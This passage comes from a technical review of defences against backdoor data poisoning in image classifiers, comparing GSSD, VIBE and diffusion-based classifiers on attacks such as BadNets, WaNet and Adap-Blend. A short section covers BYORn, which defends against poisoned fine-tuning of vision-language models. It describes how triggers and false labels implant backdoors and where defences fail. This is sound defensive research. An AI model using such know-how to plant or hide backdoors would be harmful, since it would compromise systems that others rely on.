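| Trained on poisoned labels | 75.1% / 6.00% | 76.7% / 76.40% | 92.4% / 0.42% |

CLIP did as well as SimCLR without any training on the poisoned dataset. That would save the defender time, particularly on larger images, where SimCLR took almost three quarters of GSSD's running time. But the defender has to trust CLIP's supplier. The good result for WaNet with features from poisoned labels is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it.

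Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, also find that the features matter more than the test applied to them. They studied FLIP, an attack that installs a backdoor by changing only training labels. After 1,500 label changes on CIFAR-10, the model classifies 99.7% of triggered test images from the source class as the target class.

For each training image, Dey and Islam counted how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. They measured how well this count separated false labels from true ones using AUROC, the probability that a random false label has a higher count than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. In a dog-to-cat attack, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public self-supervised network.

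The score was 0.995 on features from a network trained on the correct labels. A defender wouldn't have that network, but the result shows that the damage comes from fitting false labels, not from training with labels in general. These experiments don't show whether a trigger shifts an image's features, because FLIP's training images contain no trigger.

Dey and Islam also tried a method close to a very simple version of GSSD's density ratio. They compared each image's features with the average features of its own label and of every other label, and deleted images that fitted another label much better. If features were spread equally in all directions, and by the same amount in every class, this would rank suspicious images as a density ratio does. The method worked well against an attack that made the model classify trucks as deer, where deleting 6% of the data gave a lower ASR than SPECTRE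 achieved by deleting 20%. On three pairs of more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack survived.

### Filtering alone is often not enough

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows that the relabelled images are essential against some attacks. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Training | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
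| Poisoned set | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 81.0% |
| Poisoned set, then fine-tuning on relabelled images | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Clean part only | 95.9% | 51.0% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Clean part and relabelled images together | 3.7% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Clean part, then fine-tuning on relabelled images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Filtering hardly weakened BadNets, which makes sense because the attack needs few poisoned images. GSSD keeps about 3,000 images labelled "airplane" as clean. If just 2.5% of those carry the trigger, 75 poisoned images remain, the same number that was enough for Turner and colleagues' patch attack.

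Fine-tuning on the relabelled images broke the backdoor even in a network that had already trained on the whole poisoned set. The success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 100% to 1.5%, while clean accuracy dropped by only about one point. The fine-tuning took two passes through 1,500 images, which amounts to 24 updates of the network if the batch size was the same as in the main training.

Training on the relabelled images last worked better against BadNets and Blend than mixing them in from the start, but it gave lower clean accuracy. For BadNets, clean accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 93.8% when the images were mixed in. One possible reason is that the relabelled set contains no images labelled "airplane", so a network that trains only on this set at the end may predict that class less often, even for real airplanes. This can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy was not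 lower for WaNet.

### Why the attack fails even when most new labels are wrong

GSSD's relabelling accuracy was around 90% for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA, but only 42.1% for Adap-Patch and 36.5% for Adap-Blend. Yet the final ASRs for those two were 0.23% and 0.22%, lower than for most of the others.

Sabolić and colleagues attribute the low relabelling accuracy to the triggered images' similarity to the target class. Another likely cause, which their paper doesn't mention, is that at least 325 of the roughly 825 images GSSD relabels are real airplanes. If the published figures count every relabelled image, the accuracy can be at most 61%.

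The published accuracy of 42.1% on 825 images means about 347 correct labels, all of which must belong to poisoned images. GSSD selected at most 500 poisoned images, so it recovered the original label for at least 69% of them. The same calculation gives at least 60% for Adap-Blend. If the published accuracy covers only poisoned images, these bounds don't hold and the densities gave the wrong class in most cases. Relabelling BadNets images at a poisoning rate of 1% would help show which reading is right, because the same cap would apply to an attack that GSSD otherwise handles well.

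Under either reading, many new labels are wrong, but a wrong label can still help to remove the backdoor. GSSD never gives a suspect image its old label, so a triggered truck may be relabelled as a ship or a frog but not as an airplane. Every triggered image in the fine-tuning set therefore trains the network not to associate the trigger with "airplane", and ASR measures only how often the trigger still produces that label.

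Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, rely on a similar effect. They train one network on the poisoned labels, then train a second to copy the first network's predictions with the class named in each image's label removed. For a triggered truck labelled "airplane", the second network learns only how the first divides its remaining probability among the other nine classes. They expect this to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class.

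For Adap-Patch, however, training on the clean part alone had already reduced the ASR to 0.18%, and it was slightly higher after fine-tuning, so the relabelled images can't be the reason it is low. Adap-Patch needs more poisoned images than BadNets, so a few leftover ones do less harm. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for Adap-Blend.

Dey and Islam found a similar mismatch between how well a defence detects false training labels and how well it protects the final model. Confident Learning ranked false labels better than their own method on two of four class pairs, but the models trained on the data it kept had more than twice the attack success rate.

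Wrong labels matter much more if the aim is recovery, because only correct ones teach the network to classify a truck image with a square in the corner as a truck. The final classifier may still recover most triggered images under Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, because it learned what trucks look like from thousands of clean examples and the fine-tuning is brief. Its clean accuracy of more than 92% makes this plausible, but only measuring recovery accuracy could confirm it.

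### Could a discriminative classifier do the relabelling?

Sabolić and colleagues replaced the flows with a small discriminative network that predicts the given labels from the same SimCLR features. The network failed to find the target class, but when they told the defence which class it was, the network filtered and relabelled the images about as well as the flows did. The final ASR was 0.05% for BadNets, 0.29% for Blend and 1.30% for WaNet, all slightly lower than with the flows, and clean accuracy was lower by about one point or less. They don't report how many of the network's new labels were correct.

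So the density models seem to help mainly in finding the target class. The discriminative classifier failed to find disruptive poisoning because its probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't show that an image fits no class. It is less clear why it also failed to find non-disruptive poisoning. It may have learned to recognise triggered images individually, in which case it would give ordinary trucks almost no probability of being airplanes, and the airplane label would look clean.

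Even a fully backdoored network retains much information about the original label. Huo and Wolter found that a network poisoned with BadNets ranked the correct class first or second for more than 80% of triggered images. The target class usually ranks first, so a defender who knew it could recover most of the labels by taking the network's next choice.

### When GSSD misses the target class

GSSD depends entirely on finding the target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it detected no poisoning in BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 and trained on the poisoned data unchanged. The ASR was 99.06%, the same as with no defence.

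At that rate, only 50 of the 5,050 images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger, five or six from each source class. So few trucks or frogs have little effect on a small flow fitted to thousands of airplanes, so its average density for other classes barely rises. Unfortunately, this is also when relabelling should be easiest. An airplane model that has hardly learned from trucks gives a triggered truck a very low density, so the truck label would win by a wide margin if GSSD compared the two models' densities.

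Sabolić and colleagues note that other leading defences also fail here. The attack success rate was 99.51% with ABL and 93.43% with ASD, but 2.45% with DBD, which had a clean accuracy of 91.5%. DBD trains a simple classifier on self-supervised features and drops the labels that are hard for this classifier to fit, wherever they occur in the dataset, without looking for a target class.

GSSD also assumes an all-to-one attack. In an all-to-all attack, trucks might be labelled as airplanes and airplanes as cars, so every label contains some images from another class. The test for non-disruptive poisoning might then flag every label or none. If it flagged every label, GSSD would set aside 55% of the dataset and relabel another 15%. The researchers treat such attacks as out of scope and suggest future work on a defence that doesn't need to detect the target class.

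### An indirect comparison with a later defence

No one seems to have independently replicated GSSD. The closest thing to a later comparison is a 2025 paper from its first author's group on VIBE, the method that treats the clean label as a hidden quantity. Sabolić and colleagues cite GSSD there but don't test it, so their claim that VIBE consistently outperforms previous defences is untested for GSSD.

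Six attacks on CIFAR-10 appear in both papers, with the same poisoning rates and nearly identical results for the undefended network, so a rough comparison is possible. The VIBE figures are for the version with the lowest average ASR.

| Attack | GSSD: accuracy / ASR | VIBE: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7% / 0.14% | 94.4% / 0.1% |
| Blend | 92.2% / 0.77% | 94.6% / 0.0% |
| WaNet | 93.7% / 1.35% | 94.3% / 0.7% |
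| Label-Consistent | 92.8% / 0.06% | 93.0% / 6.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 92.4% / 0.23% | 94.5% / 8.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 92.7% / 0.22% | 94.5% / 9.0% |

On these attacks, VIBE averages 94.2% clean accuracy and a 4.1% ASR, compared with 92.6% and 0.5% for GSSD. GSSD is much better at stopping the last three attacks, while VIBE has higher clean accuracy on every attack. The two defences use different self-supervised training, so we can't attribute the differences to the density models alone.

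## Treating the clean label as a hidden variable

VIBE, a later method by Sabolić and colleagues, treats every training label as a possibly corrupted copy of a clean label that the defender can't see. It infers the clean labels and trains the classifier on them. Unlike GSSD, it can correct labels without first finding the target class.

### Two explanations for one label

Let $x_i$ be a training image, $y_i$ the label it came with, and $l$ its unknown clean label, which can be any of $K$ classes. Under VIBE's model, the image carries the label $y_i$ with probability

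$$p(y_i\mid x_i) = \sum_{l=1}^{K} p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i).$$

The factor $p(l\mid x_i)$ is the clean classifier, which the defender keeps for test time. The factor $p(y_i\mid l,x_i)$ models the labelling as the probability that image $x_i$ is labelled $y_i$ when its true class is $l$.

Suppose the truck with a square in its corner and the label "airplane" comes from a dataset with only two classes, truck and airplane. The clean classifier currently gives "truck" a probability of 90% and "airplane" 10%. In the dataset, 10% of trucks and all airplanes carry the label "airplane". The image could be a correctly labelled airplane, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 to the sum, or a mislabelled truck, which contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total is 0.19.

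The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities over all images. Sabolić and colleagues acknowledge that maximising it doesn't necessarily reveal the clean labels. A fully backdoored network can classify every triggered truck as an airplane. Paired with a labelling model in which labels never change, it predicts every given label correctly and reaches the highest possible likelihood. VIBE's protection must therefore come from the restrictions it places on the solution.

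### A lower bound on the likelihood

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to optimise, so VIBE introduces a guess $q_i(l)$ about the clean label of each image. These guesses are called pseudolabels. Multiplying and dividing by $q_i(l)$ changes nothing, and then Jensen's inequality applies, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

$$\ln\sum_{l} q_i(l)\,\frac{p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i)}{q_i(l)} \;\ge\; \sum_{l} q_i(l)\,\ln\frac{p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i)}{q_i(l)}.$$

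For the triggered truck, the left side is ln 0.19 = −1.66. If the guess is "truck" with certainty, the right side is ln 0.09 = −2.41. The two sides are equal when the guess follows Bayes' rule, which gives 10/19 (53%) for "airplane" and 9/19 (47%) for "truck".

Training uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the network fixed and improves the pseudolabels, and the M-step holds the pseudolabels fixed and improves the network. The best possible value of the bound equals the log-likelihood, so the backdoored solution scores just as well on the bound.

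### Assigning images to classes with a quota

VIBE infers all the clean labels together and requires the share of images assigned to each class to match an assumed proportion $\pi_l$. If it inferred each label separately, the triggered truck would keep the label "airplane" by 53% to 47%.

For $N$ images, write $P_{il} = p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i)$ and $Q_{il} = q_i(l)/N$. The E-step then solves

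$$\max_{Q}\;\sum_{i,l} Q_{il}\ln P_{il} + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_l Q_{il} = \frac{1}{N},\quad \sum_i Q_{il} = \pi_l.$$

This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to shops. Each image is a warehouse holding $1/N$ of the goods, each class is a shop that needs a share $\pi_l$, and shipping image $i$ to class $l$ costs $-\ln P_{il}$. The entropy $H(Q)$ is larger when the assignments are more spread out, and a larger $\lambda$ gives it less weight.

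The solution has the form $Q_{il} = u_i\,P_{il}^{\lambda}\,v_l$, with one multiplier for each image and one for each class. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds the multipliers by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table until the row and column sums match their required values.

### Four images by hand

Suppose the dataset has two airplanes, a triggered truck labelled "airplane", and an ordinary truck. The classifier gives "truck" a probability of 20% for each airplane and 90% for each truck. As before, airplanes always keep their label and 10% of trucks become "airplane". We assume the two classes are equally common, so each must receive two images, and set $\lambda = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

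| Image | Given label | $P$ for airplane | $P$ for truck | Truck share by Bayes' rule | Truck share with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | airplane | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| Airplane | airplane | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| Triggered truck | airplane | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 47% | 80% |
| Truck | truck | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 100% | 100% |

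Dividing each row by its sum gives the Bayes' rule column. Those shares add up to 1.52 trucks and 2.48 airplanes, but there should be two of each. To correct this, we multiply the truck column by 2/1.52 and the airplane column by 2/2.48, then rescale each row to add up to 1. The triggered truck is now 59% truck, so its label has already changed from airplane to truck.

Repeating these steps eventually multiplies every truck entry by about 4.44 relative to its airplane entry. The triggered truck then has 0.40 for truck and 0.10 for airplane, which gives it a truck share of 80%. The truck shares now add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2, as required. The triggered image changes class because it is the most truck-like of the three images labelled "airplane".

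VIBE uses $\lambda = 25$, which raises every entry of the table to the 25th power before the rescaling. Each pseudolabel then puts almost all its probability on one class, and the triggered truck is labelled a truck with near certainty. Setting $\lambda$ this high makes the bound looser than the one from Jensen's inequality, but gives the network clearer labels to learn from.

### When the quota helps

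In the usual CIFAR-10 example with 10% poisoning, 10,000 of the 50,000 images are labelled "airplane". Equal class proportions allow only 5,000, which rules out the backdoored solution that treats every given label as correct. VIBE must reassign half of these images, and it chooses those that best fit another class.

The quota is less useful at low poisoning rates. It also can't expose an all-to-all attack, because each class loses as many images as it gains, so the given labels still meet the quota exactly. The defence then needs another way to tell the clean labels from the false ones.

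The quota would cause mislabelling if the classes really differed in size. Suppose a clean dataset had 10,000 airplanes and 5,000 images of each of nine other classes. Equal proportions would allow only 5,500 airplanes, so VIBE would have to assign 4,500 correctly labelled airplanes to other classes.

In principle, VIBE can learn the class proportions, since it calculates them from trainable parameters. But the paper multiplies these parameters by 0.02 before converting them to proportions. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 30,000 updates, plain gradient descent on the average loss could change the ratio between two classes by only about 2%. So VIBE in effect keeps the proportions it starts with. The classes in the benchmark datasets are equal or nearly equal in size, so results on them don't show how much this matters.

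### Updating the network

With the pseudolabels fixed, the M-step minimises

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{l} q_i(l)\Big[\ln p(l\mid x_i) + \ln p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\Big].$$

The term with $p(l\mid x_i)$ is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, with pseudolabels in place of the given labels. The other term trains the labelling model to fit the change from pseudolabels to given labels.

The main version of VIBE makes 30,000 such updates with 256 images each and infers new pseudolabels every 1,000 updates. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, one round of inference took 36.5 seconds.

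### A bell curve on a sphere

VIBE scales each image's list of features to length 1, so every image becomes a point $v$ on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. It describes each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve for directions:

$$p(v\mid l) = C_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_l\cdot v}.$$

The vector $\mu_l$ is the class's prototype, the direction where the density is highest. The product $\mu_l\cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between the image and the prototype, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A larger $\kappa$ concentrates the distribution around the prototype, and $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal 1 in $d$ dimensions.

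Every class has the same $\kappa$, so $C_d(\kappa)$ cancels in Bayes' rule:

$$p(l\mid x) = \frac{\pi_l\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_l\cdot v}}{\sum_{l'}\pi_{l'}\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_{l'}\cdot v}}.$$

This is a softmax, the formula that ordinary classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, with a score of $\kappa\,\mu_l\cdot v + \ln\pi_l$ for each class. If an image has a cosine of 0.9 with the truck prototype and 0.2 with the airplane prototype, the two classes have equal proportions, and $\kappa = 10$, then the odds favour "truck" over "airplane" by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100 to 1.

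VIBE is therefore a density-based classifier in the sense that we can derive its predictions from one density per class, but it never fits those densities to the features. The M-step trains the network to rank the pseudolabel above the other classes, which changes the features, while GSSD keeps its features fixed and trains each flow to give a high density to the images with one label.

The value of $\kappa$ also shows that the densities don't describe the data realistically. A ResNet-18 normally produces 512 features, and in that many dimensions images drawn from the distribution with $\kappa = 10$ would have an average cosine of only about 0.02 with their own prototype, so they would be spread over almost the whole sphere. An average cosine of 0.9 would require a $\kappa$ of more than 2,000. In practice VIBE's classifier is an ordinary network with a normalised last layer, and like any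 softmax classifier it can't indicate that an image fits no class.

### Two models of the labelling

The labelling model has its own prototypes, one for each given label. The simpler version of VIBE assumes that the given label depends only on the clean class, so every truck has the same chance of being labelled "airplane". The full version also lets the image affect this chance, by adding the image's features to the class prototype before comparing the result with the label prototypes.

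This could help against a backdoor because the labelling model can learn to respond to the trigger. In the four-image example, suppose the model learns that trucks with the square almost always carry the label "airplane". The factor for the triggered truck then rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and Bayes' rule gives about 90% for "truck" even without the quota. Because the trigger explains the given label, that label is no longer evidence against "truck".

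The simpler version's labelling model is a readable table, which an investigator could use to see which classes an attacker had targeted. With the full version, the defender has to average over the images to get such a table. Sabolić and colleagues tested the simpler version with an all-to-all attack that relabelled about 10% of each CIFAR-10 class. The recovered table resembled the true one, with 10% to 20% of each class moved to another label.

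### Starting from features learned without labels

Expectation-maximisation can converge to a poor solution, depending largely on where it starts. If VIBE began with a random network, it would learn which images belong together mainly from the given labels. Sabolić and colleagues therefore pre-train the network on the poisoned images without their labels, using the self-supervised method All4One.

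If the trigger is non-disruptive, a triggered truck then starts among other trucks. Most of those trucks carry the correct label, so the classifier learns to label that region "truck", and the E-step can override the few labels that disagree. This may also explain why VIBE succeeds against all-to-all attacks, where the quota doesn't help.

With pre-training, VIBE converged faster, reached a higher lower bound and classified new images better. A high bound alone is little evidence of whether the model has a backdoor, since a backdoored solution can also have one. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the full version reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

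Pre-training also takes up most of VIBE's running time. On CIFAR-100 it took 8.5 hours, and the rest of VIBE took 0.9 hours. The rival defence ASD took 3.8 hours in total, so the paper's claim that the two need similar time holds only if we leave out pre-training or the defender has already done it.

### Removing an outlying group

A clean-label attack leaves VIBE with no false label to correct, so the network can still learn to connect the trigger with the target class. VIBE therefore tries to remove the poisoned images before training.

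It links each image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the self-supervised feature space and uses a community-detection algorithm to divide the images into $K+1$ groups, one more than the number of classes. It then deletes the group with the greatest average distance from the others if that distance exceeds 0.275. The table shows how this affects the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | VIBE without removal | VIBE with removal |
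|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Consistent | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| SIG | 98.0% | 45.0% | 14.7% |
| CLBA | 80.0% | 89.3% | 14.1% |

Inferring hidden labels gave no protection against CLBA, so all of the protection against that attack came from the removal step. Several competing defences did better against the other two attacks. With ASD, for example, the attack success rate was 0.9% for Label-Consistent and 1.0% for SIG, but 98.0% for CLBA.

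Sabolić and colleagues write that clean-label attacks are much easier to defend against than other attacks. Their own results don't fit this claim, because the clean-label attacks SIG and CLBA succeed more often against the full version of VIBE than any poisoned-label attack they tested on CIFAR-10.

Distance thresholds of 0.25, 0.275 and 0.30 gave almost the same results, but the test used only BadNets, where there is no distant group to remove. It doesn't show whether the threshold would work for a clean-label attack that moved the images less.

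The removal step may also affect some poisoned-label results. VIBE's BadNets trigger for ImageNet-30 is an Apple logo, and a similar logo moved images far from the clean data in the features that GSSD used. If the same happens in VIBE's features, VIBE may have removed the poisoned images, in which case the hidden labels would explain little of its 0.1% ASR.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the ASR for the two versions of VIBE and the two competing defences with the lowest average ASR. The Frequency attack hides its trigger by altering the image's frequency spectrum.

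| Attack | ABL | DBD | VIBE, simpler version | VIBE, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Frequency | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 81.9% | 99.9% | 36.7% | 9.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
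| Average | 12.2% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The paper reports averages of 16.0% for ABL and 17.7% for DBD, but the eight individual results for each method average 12.2% and 13.5%. VIBE therefore leads the best rival by 9 percentage points, not the "over 12" that Sabolić and colleagues report. They did give ABL an advantage by choosing its main setting separately for each attack to get the lowest ASR.

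Most of VIBE's lead comes from Adap-Blend. Without that attack, DBD averages 1.2%, ABL 2.2% and the full version of VIBE 2.4%. VIBE still has much better clean accuracy, averaging 94.3% compared with about 91% for DBD and 88% for ABL. So the results support the claim that VIBE rarely fails badly and loses little accuracy, but not that it outperforms every earlier defence against every attack.

The full version's strong results against Blend and Adap-Blend fit the idea that its labelling model learns to respond to the trigger. Against Adap-Patch, however, the full version reduced ASR only to 8.6%, while the simpler version reduced it to 1.1%. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Adap-Patch leaves two thirds of its triggered training images with their true labels, so the trigger is a poor predictor of the given label, which may make the more flexible model harder to train.

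Sabolić and colleagues also combined BadNets and the Label-Consistent attack in one dataset. DBD had stopped each attack on its own but failed against the combination, with an ASR above 99% for both triggers and a clean accuracy of 79.1%. VIBE kept the ASR at about 2% and clean accuracy at 93.5%. VIBE may do better partly because it doesn't sort the images into trusted and untrusted sets, so sorting mistakes can't affect the rest of the training.

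On CIFAR-100, the full version of VIBE had an average ASR of 0.5% over four attacks, compared with 15.5% for ASD, the best competing defence. This is better evidence for VIBE than the CIFAR-10 average, because VIBE contained all four attacks, including Blend and WaNet, which ASD failed to contain.

### Frozen features and 1,000 classes

A defender can also skip the pre-training and use a public feature network. To test this, Sabolić and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the parts of VIBE that follow it. They fixed each given label's prototype at the average of the features of the images with that label.

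The ImageNet-1k experiments covered BadNets, Blend, WaNet and two versions of an attack that targets many classes at once. The simpler version of VIBE had 83.0% clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of 0.0%, compared with 81.6% and 1.0% for DBD using the same features.

However, the attacks were weak, with an average ASR of only 3.7% against logistic regression, a plain linear classifier with no defence. The test shows that VIBE can handle 1,000 classes without losing accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that VIBE protects against a strong backdoor.

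On CIFAR-100, a harder test of frozen features, logistic regression had an average ASR of 57.7%. The simpler version of VIBE reduced this to 0.0% and raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 92.3%. Frozen DINOv2 features also helped on CIFAR-10, where they brought the ASR for Adap-Blend below 1% with both versions of VIBE. This suggests that VIBE's difficulty with Adap-Blend comes at least partly from the features it learns from the poisoned images.

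### Comparison with GSSD

On the CIFAR-10 attacks tested in both papers, GSSD has a lower average ASR than VIBE but also a lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet-30, VIBE is better on both measures. Sabolić and colleagues reported that GSSD had an average ASR of 0.59% and a clean accuracy of 93.9% against BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Against the same three attacks, the full version of VIBE had an ASR of 0.1% each and a clean accuracy close to 97%.

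The difference in pre-training could affect either comparison, although VIBE reports competitive results with SimCLR too. GSSD also assumes a single target class, which is true of every attack the two papers share. That assumption lets it discard most of the suspicious label's images, whereas VIBE keeps nearly everything. This may explain why GSSD stops the adaptive attacks better and VIBE is more accurate on clean images.

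VIBE has a clear advantage when GSSD's assumptions don't hold. It stopped the all-to-all attack, which GSSD doesn't address, and it remained effective against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where GSSD fails.

### Does VIBE recover the original class?

Sabolić and colleagues write that a lower ASR "indicates more accurate recognition of poisoned samples", but ASR only sets an upper limit on recovery accuracy. For Adap-Blend, that limit is 91%.

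The pseudolabels are better evidence. They match 99% of the clean labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. Sabolić and colleagues don't say which attack or poisoning rate these figures refer to. This matters because at a poisoning rate of 1%, the given labels would already match 99% of the clean ones, so a method that changed nothing would do as well.

If the figures refer to the usual poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker relabelled 5,000 images and VIBE got 500 labels wrong on CIFAR-10. Even if all 500 belonged to poisoned images, VIBE would have restored the original labels of 90% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, it got 2,500 labels wrong, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only 50%.

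The true figure for CIFAR-10 is probably well above 90%. When Sabolić and colleagues used VIBE to detect poisoned images, it flagged 99% of those poisoned with BadNets, 96% with Blend and 98% with WaNet, along with at most about 1% of the clean images. If VIBE flags an image when its pseudolabel differs from its given label, clean images would account for most of the 500 errors, since 1% of the 45,000 clean images is 450.

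These pseudolabels give the network thousands of triggered trucks labelled "truck", which directly trains it to ignore the trigger. It therefore very likely recovers the true labels of most triggered test images under BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Recovery is less certain under Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, because the paper reports neither pseudolabel accuracy nor detection results for them.

### From class labels to free text

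Vision-language models take an image and a written request and answer in words. A company that fine-tunes one on examples from outside sources faces the same threat as before, except that the attacker changes a written response instead of a class label. *BYORn* (Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for this case.

*BYORn* relies on the fact that a poisoned response often makes little sense for its image. If a photograph of a truck comes with the response "a bowl of fruit", a model that has already learned to describe images will assign that response a low probability. *BYORn* identifies such responses during fine-tuning and replaces them with responses the model generates itself, so the trigger no longer appears with the attacker's text.

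VIBE's idea of treating the given answer as suspect and training on an inferred one still applies when the answers are sentences, but most of its method does not. VIBE can add up the probabilities of ten or even 1,000 clean labels, but nobody can do this for every possible sentence. We also can't set a quota for each sentence, because we don't know in advance how often it should occur.

VIBE's main version learns everything from the poisoned dataset, but *BYORn* relies on the knowledge of a pre-trained model, which must be free of backdoors and already able to give sensible answers before fine-tuning. The model is least likely to meet the second requirement when the fine-tuning is meant to teach it something new. A general model may rate a correct but specialised description of an X-ray as implausible, and replacing the description with the model's own answer would remove the information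 that the company wanted to add.

The defence could also miss an attack, for example if the attacker wrote an accurate caption that also recommends a particular brand of truck. That would be much harder to identify as implausible than a caption describing a bowl of fruit. Sabolić and colleagues report that the defence remains effective against attacks designed to get around it and gives a better trade-off between ASR and performance on clean tasks than earlier methods.

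The two methods also optimise different bounds. VIBE raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the given labels, but a backdoored network can also assign those labels high likelihood. *BYORn*'s training signal corresponds to an estimate of an upper bound on the average loss over clean data, so lowering the bound pushes down the loss the defender cares about. How much this guarantees depends on how close the bound is to the actual loss.

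Recovery is defined more loosely for text than for class labels. A triggered photograph of a truck has one original class, but many captions describe it correctly, and the model's replacement will rarely match the deleted response word for word. Researchers can count how often the attacker's text appears, much as they measure ASR, but to measure recovery they have to judge whether the new answer is correct and as useful as the original.

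## Using diffusion models to classify or clean triggered images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which lets it generate a new image from pure noise step by step. To defend against a backdoor, it can replace the suspect classifier and choose the class that best explains the image. It can also redraw the image without the trigger, so that the suspect classifier labels the cleaned version.

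### Classifying by denoising error

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix each training image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As the noise level $t$ increases, the image goes from almost noise-free to almost pure noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image, $t$ and the class label $y$, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added.

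The same error can be used for classification. The defender adds noise to a test image, runs the network once for each class, repeats this with other noise samples, and picks the class with the smallest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\,\right].$$

If the image shows a truck, the label "truck" helps the network to tell wheels from noise, while the label "frog" misleads it.

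Choosing the class with the smallest error approximates Bayes' rule. With the right weight for each noise level, the error plus a constant is an upper bound on $-\ln p(x\mid y)$, so a small error suggests a high density. Standard training uses different weights, and the bound may be looser for some classes than for others, so the class with the smallest error doesn't always have the highest density. This method also treats all classes as equally common, which helps when an attacker has inflated the target class's share of the training data.

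### Diffusion classifiers trained on poisoned data

A perfect density model of poisoned data keeps the backdoor, so a diffusion classifier trained on it needs some imperfection or extra step to recover the original label. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 poisoned with a BadNets attack, with a small black-and-white square as the trigger. They compared a diffusion classifier trained on the poisoned data with an ordinary ResNet-18.

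They also tried a filter that ignores the largest 10% of the denoising errors. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR.

| Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | Diffusion classifier | Diffusion classifier with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.9% / 99.4% | 95.6% / 62.4% | 92.3% / 13.6% |
| 5% | 94.6% / 100% | 94.8% / 97.0% | 91.8% / 39.0% |
| 10% | 94.1% / 100% | 94.7% / 98.6% | 90.9% / 45.7% |

Without the filter, the diffusion classifier resists the attack only at the lowest poisoning rate, and even there the attack succeeds more than half the time. Adding the filter makes the classifier much more resistant but lowers clean accuracy by three to four points.

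A made-up example shows why leaving out the trigger helps. Suppose an image of a truck has a 3 × 3 square as its trigger, and the target class is "deer". Over the 1,015 pixels outside the square, the average error is 0.0500 under "truck" and 0.0502 under "deer". On the nine pixels of the square, it is 0.20 under "truck", because no image with that label has a square there, and 0.05 under "deer". The total error is 52.6 for "truck" and 51.4 for "deer", so the image is classified as "deer" because of just nine pixels. Without the square, the totals are 50.8 for "truck" and 51.0 for "deer", so the image is correctly classified as "truck".

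The filter therefore relies on the trigger's effect being concentrated in a few pixels. Discarding the worst 10% of errors should help much less against a faint overlay like Blend or a warp like WaNet, which would spread its effect over the whole image, but the experiment tested only the square trigger.

Pan and colleagues write that the filter "cures the classification ability" of the model when a trigger is present, but they didn't measure recovery accuracy, which they would need to show this. If their ASR leaves out images that already belong to the target class, as is usual, recovery with the filter can't exceed 86% at a poisoning rate of 1% or 54% at 10%.

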